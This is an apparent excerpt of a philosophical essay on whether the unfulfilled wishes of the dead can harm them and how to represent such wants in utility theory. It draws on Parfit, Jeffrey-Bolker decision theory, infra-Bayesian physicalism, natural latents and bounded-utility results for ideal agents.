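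When a void want contributes nothing, treating a want as void leads to the same choices about prayers as treating it as frustrated. The two verdicts can still lead to different choices about other things. For example, parents who are sure that there are no souls might wonder whether to raise a child to want such prayers. If the want counts as frustrated, they would be giving the child something bad, but a void want does no harm of this kind.

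The third verdict is that Agnes wanted something real under a mistaken description, such as being remembered or having her community perform the proper rite. That may be true of some people, but the executor could make almost any want count as satisfied by loosening its description after discovering that its object doesn't exist. The executor needs independent evidence for the looser description, such as a letter in which Agnes says she would like the prayers even if they did nothing for her soul.

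### Utility as a computation on physical worlds

A theorist could try to avoid these questions by starting with physics. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number. Demski (2020) calls this "reductive utility" and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Demski does not recall seeing anyone defend the whole view explicitly, but thinks many people assume much of it.

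On this view, the utility function has to identify everything the agent cares about from the physical description. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function must contain a detector for it. Agnes's function would need a soul detector, and its designer would have to decide what the detector should output when it finds no soul.

Requiring utility to be computable causes a separate problem. A program must be able to approximate a world's utility to any requested precision and then stop. But the description of a world may be infinitely long, and the program can read only a finite part of it before giving an answer.

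Demski's example is a button that you may press on any day. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as a string of digits, with 0 for each day before you press the button and 1 for the day you press it. A program that computes your payoff from this string can answer 10 once it finds a 1. But even after a billion zeros, the next digit might be 1, so the program can't answer −10, and if you never press the button it will run forever.

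The wish that a grave never be disturbed has the same structure with the values reversed. Suppose the world is worth 10 if nobody ever disturbs the grave and −10 if somebody does. A disturbance in year 300 would show that the value is −10, but no number of undisturbed years would show that it is 10. Zed's wish is easier to evaluate because a program can read the description up to the day of his funeral and stop. The difficulty comes from the word "never" rather than the person's death, since even an immortal caretaker who checked the grave every morning could not confirm that the wish had come true.

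Computable utility functions have to be continuous. This is the condition that Wyeth and Hutter impose, under which two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. To state it exactly, let ω be an infinite history, and let ω′ stand for any history that agrees with ω for the first n steps. A utility function f is continuous if, for every ω,

f(ω) = lim inf f(ω′) = lim sup f(ω′), as n → ∞,

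where "inf" and "sup" are the lowest and highest values, or the limits of those values, among the histories ω′.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the condition to an agent's history, but we can also apply it to the history of a grave. Let ω be the history in which nobody ever disturbs the grave. For every n, some histories agree with ω for n years but include a disturbance in the next year. Those histories are worth −10, while ω is worth 10. The two limits are −10 and 10, so the function is not continuous.

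Without continuity, an agent may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent whose reward for acting is always slightly higher if it waits one more step. A daughter could face the same problem if her father asked her to scatter his ashes someday and each year of delay made the ceremony slightly better. Continuity rules this out because any endless series of better and better policies contains policies that get closer and closer to a single policy, and continuity makes that policy at least as good as every policy in the series.

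Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but requiring it excludes some wishes even though a best policy exists for them. The wish about the grave is not continuous, but an agent that cares only about the grave and has finitely many options each year still has a best policy. Any disturbance happens in some particular year, so a policy that protects the grave as well as possible for every finite number of years also protects it as well as possible forever.

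A theorist can make the wish continuous by discounting later disturbances. Suppose a disturbance in year n lowers the value of the world from 10 to 10 − 20 × 0.99ⁿ. A disturbance in the first year then lowers the value by 19.8, but one in year 500 lowers it by only about 0.13. This function is easy to compute, but it describes someone who hardly minds a disturbance if it comes late enough. A person who wants the grave never to be disturbed may not accept it as a description of their wish.

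### Giving values to propositions

Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic basis. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it for economists. In this framework, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Suppose a proposition A can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which cannot both happen. Its utility is then

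U(A) = [P(A₁) · U(A₁) + P(A₂) · U(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)].

For example, a firm might cremate Zed with fire, which he values at 10, or with water, which he values at 6. If Zed gives each a probability of 0.3, the utility of "Zed is cremated" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.6 = 8. If he gives fire a probability of 0.45 and water 0.15, the utility is 9. The value of being cremated therefore depends on Zed's beliefs as well as his desires.

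In other versions of expected utility theory, the calculation ends with outcomes that have fixed values. Bolker's axioms rule out such outcomes by requiring that every proposition can be divided further. Cremation by fire divides into cases where Zed's family keeps the ashes and cases where they scatter them, and those cases divide again, without end. Broome gives the example of a swim, whose value depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and then on whether a swimmer with cramp drowns. The values at different levels only have to be consistent with each other. The averaging axiom, for example, requires that "A₁ or A₂" never rank above the better of A₁ and A₂ or below the worse.

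An agent of this kind can want the grave never to be disturbed without evaluating a whole infinite world, because it only needs to assign that outcome a probability. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for "never", 1/4 for a first disturbance in year 1, 1/8 for year 2, 1/16 for year 3, and so on. The value of its prospects is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After three quiet years, the probability of "never" has risen to 8/9, and the value to about 7.8. Demski describes the same kind of updating for the button, where each day without a press lowers the value instead. He adds that this does not solve the deeper puzzle about procrastination, because if waiting has a real benefit, an agent may put off pressing the button forever while consistently believing that it will eventually press it.

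Jeffrey's theory also suits wants that no choice can affect, like a woman's hope that her great-grandmother had a happy childhood. "She had a happy childhood" is a proposition with a probability, and the woman can rank it above its denial. In Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known rival, the agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) objects that Savage's agent has to rank every such assignment, even one on which rain brings nuclear war and dry weather brings an alien attack. To include the woman's hope, a theorist using Savage's approach would have to ask her about acts that make a childhood long ago depend on, say, tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory lets her keep her actual beliefs about what causes what.

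Using Jeffrey's theory to make decisions faces a well-known objection. Suppose people who buy funeral contracts tend to have dutiful families. Signing one would then be good news about Zed's family, but it wouldn't make his family any more dutiful. Broome replies that such objections may count against the theory as an account of decision but not as an account of value. An account of value is enough for the great-grandmother case, since the woman has no decision to make about her.

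### Propositions that the agent thinks impossible

Broome's version leaves the impossible proposition out of the ranking. Herrmann and colleagues count this as an advantage, which they call austerity, because the theory should not make an agent rank anything the agent is sure cannot happen. They would also leave out every proposition to which the agent gives zero probability.

This makes one of the verdicts on Agnes more precise. If she was certain that she had a soul, and her executor is certain that she didn't, then her ranking includes none of the outcomes the executor thinks possible. The executor can't use it to decide what to do, so the want is void. But if Agnes had doubts, her ranking includes the case in which people say the prayers and there is no soul, and the executor can use the value she gave it. Whether the want is void therefore depends on how sure she was as well as on whether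 souls exist.

Austerity can also exclude the wish that nobody ever disturbs the grave. If there is a 1% chance of a disturbance every year, the chance that the grave survives n years undisturbed is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero. "Nobody ever disturbs the grave" then has a probability of zero and drops out of the ranking, although "nobody disturbs it for a thousand years" stays in. One commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues objects that in infinite settings an event with zero probability can still happen. The omission doesn't change expected values, since an event with zero probability adds nothing to them, but the framework can no longer represent the wish as the person expressed it.

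### Kosoy's objections and a rival proposal

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of ideal agents, reviewed Demski's post and found its case weak. She agrees that physics is the wrong place to start, because an agent would have to redefine its preferences each time its physics improved. But she thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions or how the agent should revise their values after an observation. In the case of Agnes and her executor, the framework can show that their rankings don't match but offers no way to translate her want from her ranking to the executor's.

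Kosoy also doubts that rational agents need uncomputable utility functions, and argues that Jeffrey's framework may not make such functions manageable. In her counterexample, applied to the grave, somebody picks a computer program at random by flipping coins, and disturbs the grave in year n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process year by year, but the probability that the grave is ever disturbed is the probability that a random program ever halts. No algorithm can compute this probability, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy, so moving from worlds to propositions doesn't help here.

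No real grave faces that danger, and an executor can estimate ordinary risks well enough. The executor could also replace "never" with "not in the next million years", which would rarely change a decision. So Kosoy's preference for computable functions has little practical downside, though some people's wishes, taken literally, are not computable.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, keeps the utility function but applies it to computations instead of physical states. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is a theory of learning for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

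The proposal works in three steps:

1. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. Different hypotheses can describe physics in different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.
2. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform works out which computations the universe runs, according to that hypothesis.
3. The agent evaluates the result by which computations run and what they produce.

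Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on its answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe runs if someone works it out on a calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. An agent that wants diamonds would care whether the universe runs the physics used to define diamonds. Its goal therefore keeps its meaning when the agent's theory of physics changes, and the goal can concern things the agent never observes.

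Zed might not accept this translation of his wish. If only computations matter, a sufficiently detailed simulation of his cremation should count as much as a real one. Similarly, if an experience machine simulated Japan in full detail, Polly's visit to the simulated Japan might count as genuine. The proposal can distinguish the machine from reality only where the simulation leaves something out.

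The original version also has what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle: running more computations can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death would then be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself could never be bad. Such an agent could not prefer annihilation to a life of misfortune, though Hume remarked that misfortune can make life the worse of the two. The principle also has strange results for ghosts and souls. A man who cared only about the happiness of ghosts would have to consider a world without them at least as bad as one where they were all miserable. If Agnes cared only about the fate of her soul, having no soul would be at least as bad for her as having one in hell.

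Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs" and consider several explanations. People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The formalism may be wrong. An agent that seems to prefer death may be giving some probability to an afterlife, because it has never died and can't be sure what will happen. Or the principle may be correct, and people should accept its consequences. The afterlife explanation is hard to believe of a patient in unbearable pain who wants everything to end and expects nothing afterwards.

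*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. Under the old transform, an agent could never rule out that every computation was running. It can now conclude that some are not, so it can prefer a world without ghosts to a world of miserable ones. One drawback is that ruling out possibilities before applying the transform can now add possibilities to the result. Another is that an agent that starts with no idea how computations relate to physics ends up confident that they are unrelated. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to make learning harder. The 2025 post calls the lack of a learning theory for these agents the biggest remaining gap.

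### Concepts that survive translation

Another approach is to work out which concepts one model can reliably take over from another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

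For Alice to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob's is, hers must also meet a second condition, redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any one region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the details of a distant one.

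Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂. So if Bob's variable always determines Alice's, X₁ must determine Alice's variable, and by the same argument so must X₂. Redundancy is therefore necessary. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and they show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

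Natural latents don't always exist, and the standard examples are unlike the wants in this section. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on the subject for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post mentions in a note that some things people value may not exist, and commenters suggest adding unicorns, magic and divinities to the test cases.

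We can still apply the theorem to Zed and Agnes. "Cremation" might be approximately natural, since one large group of funerals shows much the same pattern as another. If so, Zed and his executor can mean the same thing by the word even if their theories of chemistry differ. The theorem does not establish whether Zed was cremated, so she has to find that out in the usual way.

Agnes may have used the idea of a soul to explain why a friend was kind both in youth and in old age. If either period alone revealed this kindness, and the kindness accounted for the whole connection between the two periods, the executor's model must contain the same information, perhaps under the name of character. But Agnes's prayers concerned what happens to the soul after death, which the friend's conduct in those years does not reveal. That part of her idea fails the redundancy condition, so the theorem doesn't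 guarantee that the executor's model contains anything corresponding to it.

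## Which wants about unseen events should count

Agnes's want is hard to evaluate because its object may not exist. Other wants have clear objects, but counting them seems to make too much of the world matter to a person's good. A utility function defined over whole world histories can depend on any event, so someone has to decide which events it should depend on.

### The stranger who recovers

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing about it. If every desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, a conclusion he thought implausible.

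This is a problem for a measure of Parfit's good but not for a description of what he wants. Suppose he values the stranger's recovery at 5 and can pay 2 for a treatment that raises its chance from 40% to 90%. The treatment is worth 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 to him, so he pays. A function that left out the stranger would assign the payment a value of −2 and wrongly predict that he keeps his money.

Suppose a planner who adds up everyone's welfare has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, each of whom would gain 50 units of welfare from it. A hundred passengers on a train took a liking to the first patient, and each values that patient's recovery at 1 unit. If the planner counts those wants as welfare, treating the first patient is worth 150 units and treating the second is worth 50. The passengers' wants are sincere, but it is hard to believe that they make treating the first patient three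 times as valuable.

Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about the person's own life. Heathwood thinks this still allows posthumous harm, since the treatment of Zed's remains is intuitively about Zed. Heathwood also considers counting only a person's aims. This would exclude the stranger's recovery, which is not one of Parfit's aims, but include Zed's cremation, which Zed acted to bring about by making his wish known. But if Parfit pays for the stranger's treatment, the recovery becomes one of his aims too, and the original problem returns.

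It is also unclear which desires are about a person's own life. A novelist's wish for fame after her death is partly about her and partly about what strangers will think. As Kultgen notes in *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), Douglas Portmore argues that a plausible desire theory must restrict which desires count, and that the necessary restrictions rule out posthumous harm. Portmore's first objection is that nobody has plausibly defined "about one's own life" so that it includes wishes for posthumous prestige.

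His second complaint is that how well off a person is now should not depend on what happens later, which rules out every posthumous event. This is a serious objection to theories that calculate welfare moment by moment, but it has less force against theories that assign one number to a whole life.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* gives a different reason to doubt Parfit's remedy of counting only desires about one's own life. In its example, an author spends years on a manuscript and wants above all for others in his field to read it. This desire is clearly about his own life, but if they read it and he never finds out, some people will doubt that he benefits, just as they doubt that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery. They doubt it because Parfit never hears of the recovery, and his remedy doesn't address that.

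Overvold's stricter rule leaves out desires for anything that could happen when the person no longer exists, because he found it hard to see how such events could serve the person's interests. But this also excludes some desires about events during the person's life. A son can be alive and well when his father no longer exists, so the rule implies that the son's death does not in itself harm a living father who wanted him to live. *Whether to care about the desires of the dead*, a forum post, raises a similar difficulty by comparing time with space. If I can want my brother to be alive in a place where I am not, why can't I want something for a time when I no longer exist?

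The rule also counts too many desires, as Barrett explains in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (2025). You can do your duty only while you exist, so the rule counts a desire to do it. If that is your strongest desire, the rule implies that doing your duty benefits you on balance even when it leaves you badly injured. Overvold wanted to explain how self-sacrifice is possible, but his rule implies that this kind is impossible.

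Barrett proposes counting a person's desire only if it is for that person's own sake. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his, and Barrett thinks this difference is as basic to a desire as its object and strength. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. A parent may want a child's safety for both their sakes, which would explain why the child's death harms the parent too. Barrett argues that if Parfit wanted the stranger's recovery for his own sake, the wish would either reflect an unusually close bond, in which case the benefit is believable, or be as pointless as wanting to count blades of grass, which is a separate problem for desire theories.

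The last option is to keep the unrestricted theory and accept that the recovery benefits Parfit, as Lukas does in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*.

| Which desires count | Does the stranger's recovery benefit Parfit? | Can the burial be bad for Zed? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (Lukas) | Yes | Yes |
| Those about one's own life (Parfit) | No | Yes, if his remains are part of the subject |
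| Those that are one's aims | Only if he acts to bring it about | Yes, because he made his wish known |
| Those for events that require one's existence (Overvold) | No | No |
| Those one has for one's own sake (Barrett) | Not in the ordinary case | Barrett's rule leaves this open |

A formal model can include any of these rules by using one function for everything the person wants and a second, for welfare, that keeps only the terms the theory counts. The first function may also need care, because people can pursue things that don't appeal to them. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters for welfare. Someone who attends a dull ceremony out of duty wants to go only in the first sense. This distinction probably doesn't exclude Parfit's desire about the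 stranger, since his sympathy seems genuine.

### Wants that people no longer have

Zed no longer wants anything by the time his survivors bury him. We often ignore wants that living people have stopped having. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller-coaster. If the son has lost interest by then, missing the ride doesn't seem bad for him. But the dead no longer have any wants, so the same reasoning seems to dismiss every want about what happens after one's death.

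The simplest explanation of Brandt's case is that getting something benefits you only if you want it at the time. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) defends a variant of this view. At 21, Gary wants to live in Japan, but he loses interest in his twenties, and at 30 his company sends him there. Choo judges that living there does not in itself benefit him at either age. Choo does count present wants about the past. If Helen, at fifty, wants to have sung well as a student, and she did, that is good for her at fifty. On this view the burial cannot harm Zed, but a fact about the distant past could benefit someone who cares about it today.

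Defenders of posthumous harm reply that we want many things only on the condition that we still want them when the time comes. You may want to go for a walk this evening, but only if you still feel like it then. If you don't, your earlier want lapses, and staying at home neither satisfies nor frustrates it. Shaw (2020) argues in *Desire and Satisfaction* that such cases look puzzling partly because "satisfaction" covers several concepts.

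A utility function can express a conditional want. It might give 10 to histories where you still want the walk and take it, −10 to those where you still want it and stay in, and 0 to those where you no longer want it. Zed's wish can't have this form. Because he will be dead, a conditional wish for cremation would add 0 in every history, and he would then prefer the pill to the funeral contract.

But people also abandon unconditional wants. Suppose Brandt's son, at six, had insisted that he wanted the ride even if he no longer cared about it at fifty. Even then, Heathwood finds it implausible that missing the ride would harm him at all.

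David Boonin answers by distinguishing two kinds of harm, which Asker explains in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (2024) with the example of Chris. For years Chris has an unconditional desire to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week before it, his tastes change, and his friends play the easy listening music he now prefers. In Boonin's terms, they harm him in the whole-life sense, because they frustrate a desire he had during his life, but benefit him in the remaining-life sense, which covers only desires he has from the birthday onwards. Boonin thinks Brandt's case seems absurd only because we are thinking of the remaining-life sense.

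Formally, the whole-life sense adds up the utility functions a person has at different times. Chan reports that Boonin favours being neutral between our past, present and future desires. Suppose a woman spends ten years wanting to be a Buddhist in old age and the next fifty wanting to be a Christian. Each year counts as 1 if that year's desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. If she ends up a Christian, the total is 50 − 10 = 40.

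Asker objects that this gives the wrong answer for Alex, who wants exactly one poem read at his funeral. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he replaces it with her *On Aging* before he dies. Surely his family should read *On Aging*. But both desires are unconditional, and he has no remaining life at the time of the funeral, so only the whole-life sense applies. In that sense, if the two desires are otherwise equal, either poem would be equally good for him. If he wanted *Still I Rise* for five years and *On Aging* for only a month, counting years of wanting would favour the poem he rejected.

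Asker explains that Alex abandoned his first desire by changing his mind but lost the second only because he died. Asker therefore defends a modified principle, under which frustrating a desire harms a person if they will not abandon it before the time it concerns. Wills work similarly, since a new will replaces the old one but death leaves the latest in force.

Boonin calls this restriction ad hoc, because he sees no reason why the way a desire ends should affect a person's welfare. Heathwood offers a counterexample. Suppose Brandt's son stopped wanting the ride because he hit his head rather than because he changed his mind. It still seems that we can ignore the old desire. Asker gives a similar case with the opposite verdict. Like Alex, Andy settles on *On Aging*, though he wants it read at his eightieth birthday. A few days before the birthday, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires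 about poetry, and it seems that his family should still read the poem he chose last.

These verdicts conflict if all that matters is whether a person abandoned a desire or lost it. But after his injury, the son can still consider roller-coasters and form a view about them, whereas Andy can no longer form a view about poetry. A theorist could count a lost desire only when the person can no longer reconsider the matter. That rule fits the son, Andy and Zed, but adopting it because it fits these three cases may be overfitting.

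Portmore has two objections to the modified principle. If Alex had kept switching between the poems, which poem counted would depend on exactly when he died. And if he had dropped a lifelong, intense desire because of a sudden infatuation, the lifelong desire would not count. Asker replies that the principle states only one sufficient condition for harm, so it does not rule out harm in other cases, and that a theorist can also require the desire to be stable and long-standing. This is enough to defend the claim that some posthumous harm exists, but not enough for a utility function, which must assign a value to every history, including those in which Alex keeps changing his mind.

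| View | Which of the person's utility functions count | Easy listening for Chris | Burial for Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person must still want it | The one held at the time of the event | Good | Neither good nor bad |
| Boonin, whole-life sense | All those held during life | Good in one respect, bad in another | Bad |
| Boonin, remaining-life sense | Those held from the event onwards | Good | Neither good nor bad |
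| Asker's principle | At least the desires the person never abandons | Good | Bad |

Heathwood considers one more explanation of the roller-coaster case. Perhaps missing the ride did harm the son, but the harm occurred in his childhood, when he wanted the ride, and we can reasonably ignore past harms when deciding what to do. Parfit illustrated this attitude toward the past by imagining that he wakes in hospital and learns that he either had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have an equally painful one-hour operation tomorrow. He won't remember either. Most people would prefer to have had the longer operation yesterday, although it involved more pain in total.

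Posthumous harm could then exist but be irrelevant to anyone's decisions. If the harm to Zed lies in the past, his survivors could ignore it too. Heathwood notes several possible replies, including that other people may not be entitled to share a patient's preference for pain to be in the past, and that this preference may be reasonable for pain but not for frustrated desires. Parfit thought we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and some readers conclude that posthumous events don't matter either. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that this related inference fails because it depends on an ambiguity.

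Most of these difficulties don't arise in describing what a person wants while they are choosing, because the description can use the utility function they have at that moment. Whether a want is conditional can affect what they do. In another of Parfit's stories, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. He also expects to lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land. If his want were conditional on its own persistence, he would have no reason to bind himself.

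The difficulty returns when he inherits the land. He is no longer a socialist and asks his wife to let him keep it, so she has to choose between his two utility functions. Many readers think she has a reason to keep her promise, but Asker attributes that reason to the good the land would do for the poor. If the young man had wanted to keep the land and the older man wanted to give it away, few people would think she should stop him.

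### Ten thousand small slanders

Even after a theorist has settled which wants count and at what time, adding them up is a problem, because events after a death can go on far longer than any life. Kultgen describes Rosa, who achieves all her goals and dies contented at the age of one hundred. Her only desire about what happens after her death is a weak one, that people say only good things whenever they speak of her. Almost everyone forgets her, but her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and start a cult whose members slander her every day for thousands of years.

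Suppose Rosa's life up to her death is worth 100, and each slander lowers the value of her life by 0.01. After 10,000 slanders, that value is zero. A cult that slanders her once a day would bring it to zero in about 27 years and to about −3,550 in a thousand years.

Kultgen thinks this is absurd and concludes that posthumous harm is impossible. Changing the time of the harm doesn't help, because if the harm occurs while Rosa has the desire, then forming one weak wish turns an excellent life into one not worth living. Kultgen adds that a man who has had a wonderful life could not reasonably fear, hours before his death, that later events might make it not worth living. It also could not be reasonable for Rosa to kill herself at thirty, giving up seventy happy years, to prevent the slanders.

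The example about suicide is weaker than it looks. If Rosa already has the desire at thirty, dying would not help unless it also stopped the cult from forming. On Asker's principle, a less drastic way to avoid the harm might be to stop caring about her reputation. But someone who wants a good name has little reason to do that, just as Zed has little reason to take a pill that changes only his beliefs.

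*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) gives real examples of the opposite kind. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had lonely, unhappy lives and knew that almost nobody appreciated their work. Bramble argues that if posthumous success were good for people, theirs was so enormous that their lives would not be so unfortunate after all. With the numbers above, a life worth −50 would become a good one after about 5,000 small posthumous compliments. Bramble grants that posthumous benefits might always be slight but cannot think of a principled reason why they should be. Kultgen suggests another reply, that van Gogh may have wanted success only during his lifetime, but doubts that it works. That reply is not available for Rosa, because the story specifies what she wanted.

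These arguments also apply to living people. Kultgen describes a travelling salesperson whom an old schoolmate secretly slanders for thirty years. Ten thousand strangers could mock a living singer online in one afternoon without her ever finding out. If each of them harmed her by 0.01, together they would cancel a life worth 100. A theorist who rejects posthumous harm still faces this result, and can avoid it only by rejecting all unfelt harm, as Bramble does, or by denying that small unfelt harms add up without limit.

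### What it costs to limit the loss

One way to limit the loss is to discount each slander. If each costs 0.999 times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed

0.01 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.999) = 10,

so Rosa's life is always worth at least 90. A theorist could instead stop counting once the loss reaches 10, or count the desire as frustrated only once, however often people slander her.

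| Rule | Loss after 1,000 slanders | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | Final value of Rosa's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every slander in full | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |
| Discount by 0.999 per slander | 6.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 90 |
| Stop counting at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Count the desire as frustrated once | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.99 |

Discounting works only if the rate is steep enough. At 0.9999 per slander the maximum loss is 100, and at 0.99999 it is 1,000. The discount must also apply per slander, not per day. At 0.999 per day, a cult that slandered Rosa a hundred times a day could still cause her a loss of 1,000.

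Kultgen objects that both discounting and stopping at a limit make identical slanders do different amounts of harm. The salesperson's desire doesn't change over the thirty years, so there seems to be no reason for the last slander to matter less than the first. Under the limit of 10, the thousandth slander does as much harm as the first, and the next one does none.

Counting the desire as frustrated only once avoids this objection but implies that repetition never matters. Kultgen imagines two men, Michael and Dwight, who want equally strongly that their partners be faithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's partner cheats fifty times during a long affair. Neither man ever finds out. It is hard to believe that they are harmed equally, but they are if each man's desire counts as frustrated only once and to the same degree. A theorist could say that Dwight's desire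 was frustrated to a greater degree, or that he had many similar desires, but on either answer Rosa's losses accumulate again.

The rule does suit some wants. Someone who wants a grave never to be disturbed may think the first disturbance ruins everything. To see whether Rosa's want is like this, we could ask whether, after one slander, she would still want people to prevent the next. If she would, her want is about how many slanders there are.

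Rosa's preferences may also justify a limit on the total harm. Boonin compares felt and unfelt harms by how much the person wants to avoid each. Kultgen applies this comparison to one slander at a time, which leaves the total unlimited. But we can ask Rosa about the whole series. If she would not give up her happy life to prevent the slanders, however many there were, then by her own ranking all of them together harm her by less than 100. This gives Bramble a principled reason why the harm might stay small, at least for people with preferences like hers. A utility function of the whole history can represent such a ranking, because it needs only a total for each number of slanders, not a separate amount for each slander. The drawback is that, after enough slanders, one more makes almost no difference. And if someone cared enough about her reputation to give up her happy life to protect it,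 the claim that the slanders outweighed that life would be less absurd.

A more extreme repair gives absolute priority to what happens during life. Parfit compared a century of ecstasy with an eternity in which nothing is bad but the only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. He preferred the century and thought no number of drab days could be as good for him. If the value of Rosa's life has the same priority over posthumous harm, no number of slanders can outweigh it. But Kultgen points out that the slightest harm during life would then be worse than an endless series of the worst posthumous harms. Zed could never reasonably give up 2 during his life for the sake of his cremation, so posthumous harm would exist but hardly matter.

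Kultgen also considers the view that harms before and after death are on scales that cannot be compared. This would prevent anyone from subtracting the slanders from Rosa's happiness, but it would also leave Zed unable to weigh the price of the contract against his cremation.

A limit on each person's loss does not limit the total loss. Chan discusses the cemeteries of Paris, which were overflowing in the late 1700s. The authorities moved the remains to the Catacombs, which tourists now visit. If a million of the dead would have objected, and each lost only 0.01, the total loss would be 10,000. The living gained a great deal, so a planner who counts the dead has to compare that gain with the total loss. According to Chan, Boonin suggests weighing reasons by the strength of the desires behind them but says little about how to do this when the dead greatly outnumber the living.

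For an ideal agent such as AIXI, a limit on utility may be necessary to make decisions. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility has no upper limit, and a program can find outcomes above any chosen level, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. The agent then cannot choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

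The reason is that short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose world n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and contains 4ⁿ slanders. It contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ × 0.01 = 2ⁿ × 0.01 to Rosa's expected loss. Each world contributes twice as much as the one before, so the sum is infinite. An agent that gives every program some probability cannot avoid such worlds, because as programs get longer, the largest values they can produce grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

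De Blanc defines utility on what the agent perceives, and compares this to assuming that a person cares about perceptions of family and friends, not about the people themselves. But a similar argument applies to a function that counts slanders in the worlds that the programs describe. Limiting the agent's lifespan or senses would not help, because the slanders occur after its death. It would help to count each slander 0.999 times as much as the one before, since no world could then lower Rosa's utility by more than 10. But after 5,000 slanders, all future slanders together could lower it by only about 0.07, so an executor acting for her would have almost no reason to persuade the cult to stop.

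## Goals that combine experience with facts about the world

Rosa wanted a happy life and, less strongly, a good reputation after her death. A utility function that depends only on her experience or only on her reputation leaves out one of these goals, so a hybrid utility function takes both as inputs. How a theorist combines them affects when a person would enter an experience machine and whether events after death can affect that person's utility at all.

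### Four kinds of input

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) classifies goals by what they depend on. Its model is Cartesian because it draws a sharp boundary between agent and environment, though Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that no such boundary exists in reality. They add the agent's internal state, such as its memory or mood, to the usual model's environment, observations and actions. A utility function can depend on any of these four.

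| Input | Who has such a goal, according to Xu and Hubinger | Counterpart in Zed's case |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A machine that maximizes paperclips, or a utilitarian who does not value himself | His cremation |
| Internal states | People who value only their own pleasure | His comfort |
| Observations | People who would enter the experience machine | A letter confirming the contract |
| Actions | Deontologists, who judge acts by rules | Signing |

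A function can also depend on more than one input, which gives eleven possible mixtures. A utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules cares about the environment and actions. Someone who values both the state of the world and their own happiness, as Zed does, cares about the environment and internal states.

The entry for the experience machine is debatable. A person who enters only because life there feels good cares about internal states, and would just as willingly take a pill that produced the same feelings. Only someone who wanted the sights and sounds themselves would insist on the machine.

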